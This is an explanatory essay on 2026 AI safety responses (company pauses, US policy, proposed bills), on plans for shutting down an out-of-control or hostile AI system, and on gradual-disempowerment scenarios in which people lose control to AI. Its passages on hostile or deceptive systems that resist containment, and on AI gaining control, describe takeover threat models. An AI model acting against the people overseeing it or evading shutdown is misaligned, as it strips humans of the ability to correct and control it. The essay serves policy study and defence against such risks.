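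Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November and moved the start of its next training run from that month to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. If capability doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling.

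Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This change is more interesting because it applies inside the laboratory, where slow public deployment gives no protection. Two weeks would have been just long enough for OpenAI to trace the July attack, but it is much too short to find a flaw that appears only after months of use.

### What governments did

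The US government's most forceful action of the year came before the Hugging Face attack. In June, the Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied. In both cases, officials acted because of what the models could do, without waiting for a disaster.

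This shows that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power. But the restrictions don't seem to have lasted, since Scripps News reports that Anthropic has released updates to the same families of models in recent months. The rules were also unclear. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

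In September, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and outside auditors. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

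Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December, but it had three serious bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They consider the strongest to be the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

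The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably soon cause a disaster with more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No disclosed incident has done that much harm. Because the test is about risk, a near miss could still support the government's case, but the court would have to accept it as evidence that a much worse event could happen.

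The table shows where the main responses stood in early December 2026.

| Response | Who can enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | OpenAI | Over |
| OpenAI's training without internet access | OpenAI | In effect |
| Anthropic's release pause and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Announced on 30 November |
| White House accord | Nobody | First deadline on 31 December |
| Federal bills | Commerce Department, if passed | Not law |

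The public is worried about AI. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The exit poll result partly reflects anger about data centres, which has little to do with losing control of AI.

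*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the bill's supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

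2026 has probably not produced a warning shot by Alexander's standard. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, but almost five months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, the main federal responses were still voluntary. The incidents did lead companies to change their behavior, sometimes within a day and at real cost. A worse incident might well produce a law quickly. But if AI systems give only small warnings before harm becomes irreversible, the response, judging by 2026, would probably be short pauses and promises.

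### Shutting down a system that is out of control

If the warnings fail, people may still be able to regain control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He plans a response only for the first kind. For the second, he proposes changing critical systems in advance so that regaining control stays possible, for example by making sure people can physically shut down energy infrastructure.

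The right response also depends on whether the AI is working against people. For accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like those on stock exchanges. Against a hostile system, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people verify that the threat is gone. The mildest steps disrupt at most one data centre, the next restrict whole groups of data centres, networks or robots, and the last shut down power or production.

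Shutting down power could affect billions of people, who might lose medical care, food or water. It also might not be enough, because a contained system could still be intact. People would have to remove it before restoring power, or they would face the same threat again.

Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare for the shutdown as well as for the AI. They could secure food and medicine supplies and build backup power, which would save lives and also make leaders more willing to act. A simple calculation shows why. If a shutdown would certainly work, then counting only lives, it is worth doing when:

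chance of catastrophe without a shutdown > deaths from the shutdown / deaths from the catastrophe

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and a shutdown would kill 80 million, leaders should order the shutdown when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If better preparation cut the shutdown's toll to eight million, that threshold would fall to 0.1%. In practice, no leader would want to kill millions of people over a 1% chance. Gruetzemacher says the most drastic measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and he concedes that people may not be able to get that confidence quickly.

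His framework almost entirely omits detection and verification, which is a serious gap if the system is deceptive. His proposals are still useful because many of them don't depend on slowing AI down or solving alignment, and good food reserves would also help a country in other disasters. Circuit breakers seem least suited to cases where people come to depend on AI over many years, which he classes as accidental, because there may be no sudden change to trip them.

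## Harm that builds up through slow adoption

People could gradually lose control of their future by handing AI one useful task after another. Slow adoption delays this danger but prevents it only if people can still change course once they rely on AI.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event, typically a single superintelligent system gaining control of almost everything. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that different AI systems cause in different parts of society. These disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many individually minor emissions add up to serious harm.

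Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have ruined public debate, and criminals can hijack household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a society less damaged beforehand might have survived the same attack.

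The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the hardest to accept. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more connected. Her example is COVID, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But those economies recovered, so COVID shows that a shock can spread quickly but is little evidence about whether its effects would be permanent.

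In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers. They worry more about ordinary companies and governments using AI to serve their own interests, which could increase inequality and weaken democracy. They think these harms would be extremely serious but probably not existential.

### Why institutions serve people

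*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a better-developed argument that doesn't depend on an attacker or a collapse. It starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly give people at least some of what they want. People achieve part of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest happens because institutions depend on people. Even a dictator needs workers to tax and soldiers who will obey.

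The argument then runs as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, taxes, votes or consent.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. People therefore lose influence, and institutions have less reason to serve them.
4. With less influence, people find it harder to reverse the change.

This harm can build up without any AI system seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its operator asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want.

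### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour about 60%, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Companies grow and sell coffee because customers want it and have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, the money would go mainly to the owners of AI, and companies would shift production towards what those owners want.

Companies would have strong reasons to make this change, because a firm that checks every AI investment decision may lose to one that doesn't. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has little reason to spend four years learning to translate, so employers who later want human translators find fewer of them and buy AI instead.

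In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers might therefore see no reason to object until they had lost most of their bargaining power.

People could also grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct 95% of the economy and AI systems direct 5%. If the human part grows 3% a year and the AI part 30%, then after 20 years people are about 80% richer but direct only 15% of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

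One objection is that the AI would have owners. If it obeyed them, people would still control the economy, though perhaps very few people. That concentration of human power could be terrible for everyone else, but it is a different problem from humanity as a whole losing control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite their early advantage. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that owners would lose control to their own machines.

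### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers pushed governments to expand schooling and political rights. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, but an automated force might obey them. In October 1989, East German security forces stood back from a huge demonstration in Leipzig, and the regime fell within weeks.

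The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, uses this comparison to argue that governments should pass such a tax early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most people in these states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because their governments spend heavily on citizens who have little say in how they are ruled.

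Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a government with sources of income other than taxes can remain accountable to its people. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which supports the advice to build protections early.

Elections might continue but have little effect on government. Politicians could rely on AI to recommend laws, write them, and explain what they mean. Voters would be a little like the British monarch, who can still legally refuse to approve a law but last did so in 1708.

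### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs, art and media. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers also limited its own spread. This protection was weak, since some ideologies killed millions of people before they lost power. But if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most material, even this protection might disappear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a forum, calls this a great point, because culture has so far had to keep people productive and therefore alive.

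There is little evidence of this so far. Kulveit and colleagues point to Microsoft's erratic chatbot "Sydney". Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave similarly. The behavior persisted partly because models reproduced it easily, but it did little harm.

It is also hard to tell when cultural change is a loss. Someone who prefers an AI companion to a human one may be making a free choice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference to AI as harmless in itself but disempowering if, for example, it distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own.

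### An office that can't take its work back

Suppose a government agency employs 200 caseworkers to decide benefit claims. Each year it gives AI another tenth of the original work and cuts 20 jobs, which saves £1 million a year. The AI makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, so every step looks sensible.

If the agency ever wants the work back, it will need 200 trained caseworkers again. Assume that each experienced caseworker can train one new one per year, so that the number of trained staff doubles annually. Then:

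years to rebuild = log₂(200 / caseworkers left)

| Year | Caseworkers left | Years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0 | Nobody left to train others |

Suppose the agency could manage for two years without the AI by postponing reviews and paying some claims unchecked. It could then still stop using the AI after seven years, but not after eight. The eighth step would look like the others, since it would save the same £1 million. If half the remaining caseworkers had forgotten how to decide a claim because they only approved the AI's decisions, the agency would lose that option in year six.

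Adopting AI at half the speed would move the limit from year 8 to year 16, but it could also make the loss harder to reverse. If the agency replaced everyone in one year and regretted it the next, it could rehire many of the same people, but after 20 years of gradual replacement most of them would have retired.

Some evidence suggests that skills fade this way. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in about 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have contributed.

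*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this loss of skill as visible and, in principle, fairly easy to fix by restoring practice, but that applies to people who once had the skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that AI is likely to take the simple tasks on which beginners learn. A hospital can notice that an experienced doctor has got worse by comparing them with their earlier record, but a young doctor who never learned the skill has no such record. People may also remain responsible for emergencies they lack the experience to handle.

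In mathematical models, this process can reinforce itself. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who practise less when delegating to AI gives them better short-term results. Their skill may settle at a lasting high or low level. In this model, more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely while appearing helpful for longer. The model is deliberately simple, and nobody has fitted it to real behaviour.

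*The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes further and claims that the loss of skill can be irreversible. In its model, people learn at a rate proportional to H × (1 - D), where H is the skill they still have and D is the share of tasks they give to AI. If H reaches zero, they can't relearn even without the AI. But any skill above zero can grow again, just as one remaining caseworker could rebuild the agency in under eight years. Real societies could also relearn from textbooks, retired experts and foreign teachers. Permanent loss therefore seems unlikely for one agency, but much more plausible if every agency in every country did the same thing at the same time.

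The agency could protect itself by keeping 50 trained caseworkers. It would give up a quarter of its £10 million annual saving, but it could always take the work back within two years. A public agency might well accept that cost, though a company with cheaper rivals might not.

### Why a car crash is easier to correct than a news feed

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one crash. Social media companies have used algorithms to choose what people see for well over a decade, and researchers still disagree about how much harm this does.

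In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly blame the difficulty of tracing harm to its cause. A car crash damages the car company's reputation at once, but when a teenager who uses social media becomes depressed, the cause could be the feed, school, family, illness or several of these. They add that society has had over a century to develop expectations about transport safety. Competition made matters worse on social media because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations.

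A small effect on many people can be serious and hard to detect. Suppose a feed raises the share of teenagers who become depressed from 10% to 11%. Among 20 million teenagers, that is 200,000 extra cases. But researchers would need about 15,000 teenagers in each group of a randomised trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to keep one group off the feed long enough for a difference to appear, while most of those teenagers' friends were still using it.

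Lost influence would be harder still to measure, because there may be no injury or faulty product, and the agency's AI would be working well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, where control might shrink in steps too small to notice until people had already given up authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. These would help, but a high number wouldn't prove that people had lost control, since a company can delegate a decision to AI and still be able to overrule it.

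Governments sometimes restrict a technology before scientists agree about its harms. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook launched, while researchers were still arguing about the evidence. Australia could act that late because its government didn't depend on teenagers using social media. A government would find it much harder to withdraw an AI system that paid pensions and collected taxes.

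### Could people stop it in time?

Slow change gives politics and law time to respond, which is a strong reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would become complete. People still have votes, money and jobs that matter, and they could use them to protect their position before AI weakened it. Votes can also protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments treat them well, partly because so many of them vote. The comparison is imperfect because younger people expect to grow old themselves, and because today people still run the elections and staff the police.

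Some remedies might only shift the problem from one part of society to another. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would reduce poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it. If the government controlled AI-generated media to protect culture, it would gain more power over what voters heard. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to spend part of their AI profits on influencing policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies once did with theirs. They think limits on AI are useful mainly for delaying the process, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the money it costs. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

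People can also choose to keep human roles because they value them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still watch human tournaments. Popularity alone doesn't give people much power, though, because a strike by chess players would put little pressure on a government. It would matter more to protect the roles in which someone can refuse to cooperate, such as those of judges, soldiers and the officials who control payments.

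Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business. This seems right while AI makes costly mistakes, but companies have less reason to keep people in control as the mistakes become rare. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if a person must approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. They recommend audits, monitoring, and designs that let people reverse what an AI does.

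Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and rules. By their definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Most of the harms that worry Narayanan and Kapoor, such as inequality and mass surveillance, don't meet the second condition. A society could suffer them for generations and then recover, as many countries have recovered from dictatorship.

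The case for calling gradual disempowerment existential therefore depends on whether AI would make recovery much harder than it was after past dictatorships, all of which needed human soldiers and workers. It might, if machines could police a population and run an economy without human help. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result. His scenario requires automated industries that can sustain themselves without people, which no country is close to having.

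### The 2026 critique of gradual scenarios

The most direct criticism of these scenarios comes from Jedlička (August 2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards disaster, where every feedback makes the danger worse and hardly anyone organises to reverse it.

Jedlička expects people to respond to what they believe about AI as well as to its actual effects, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Workers who lose jobs or independence may form movements against AI, while those whose income depends on it may defend it. Countries will probably adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. He uses "social singularity" for the point when expectations of extremely advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before such AI exists. Voters' anger about data centres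 in 2026 might be an early, mild sign of this.

He disputes the claim that people would suffer a lasting loss of influence if AI made institutions less dependent on them, because people who see their influence shrinking may fight back while they still have some. He doesn't challenge the earlier claims that institutions depend on people and that AI could reduce that dependence.

This is a serious gap in the gradual scenarios, though Jedlička somewhat overstates it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to coordinate. Jedlička disagrees with them mostly about how strong the opposition would be.

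His historical examples suggest that this depends on bargaining power. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had no vote, and the government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months, because the studios still needed them to write scripts. The strike would have been much weaker if AI could have done that work. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is also hardest to see.

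Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would make people safe. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His point about differences between countries is more reassuring. If even one large country kept people in charge, the loss wouldn't be global, and other countries might be able to follow its example. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that a country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence would fall behind. It would then have to defend itself against richer countries whose citizens had less say over their governments.
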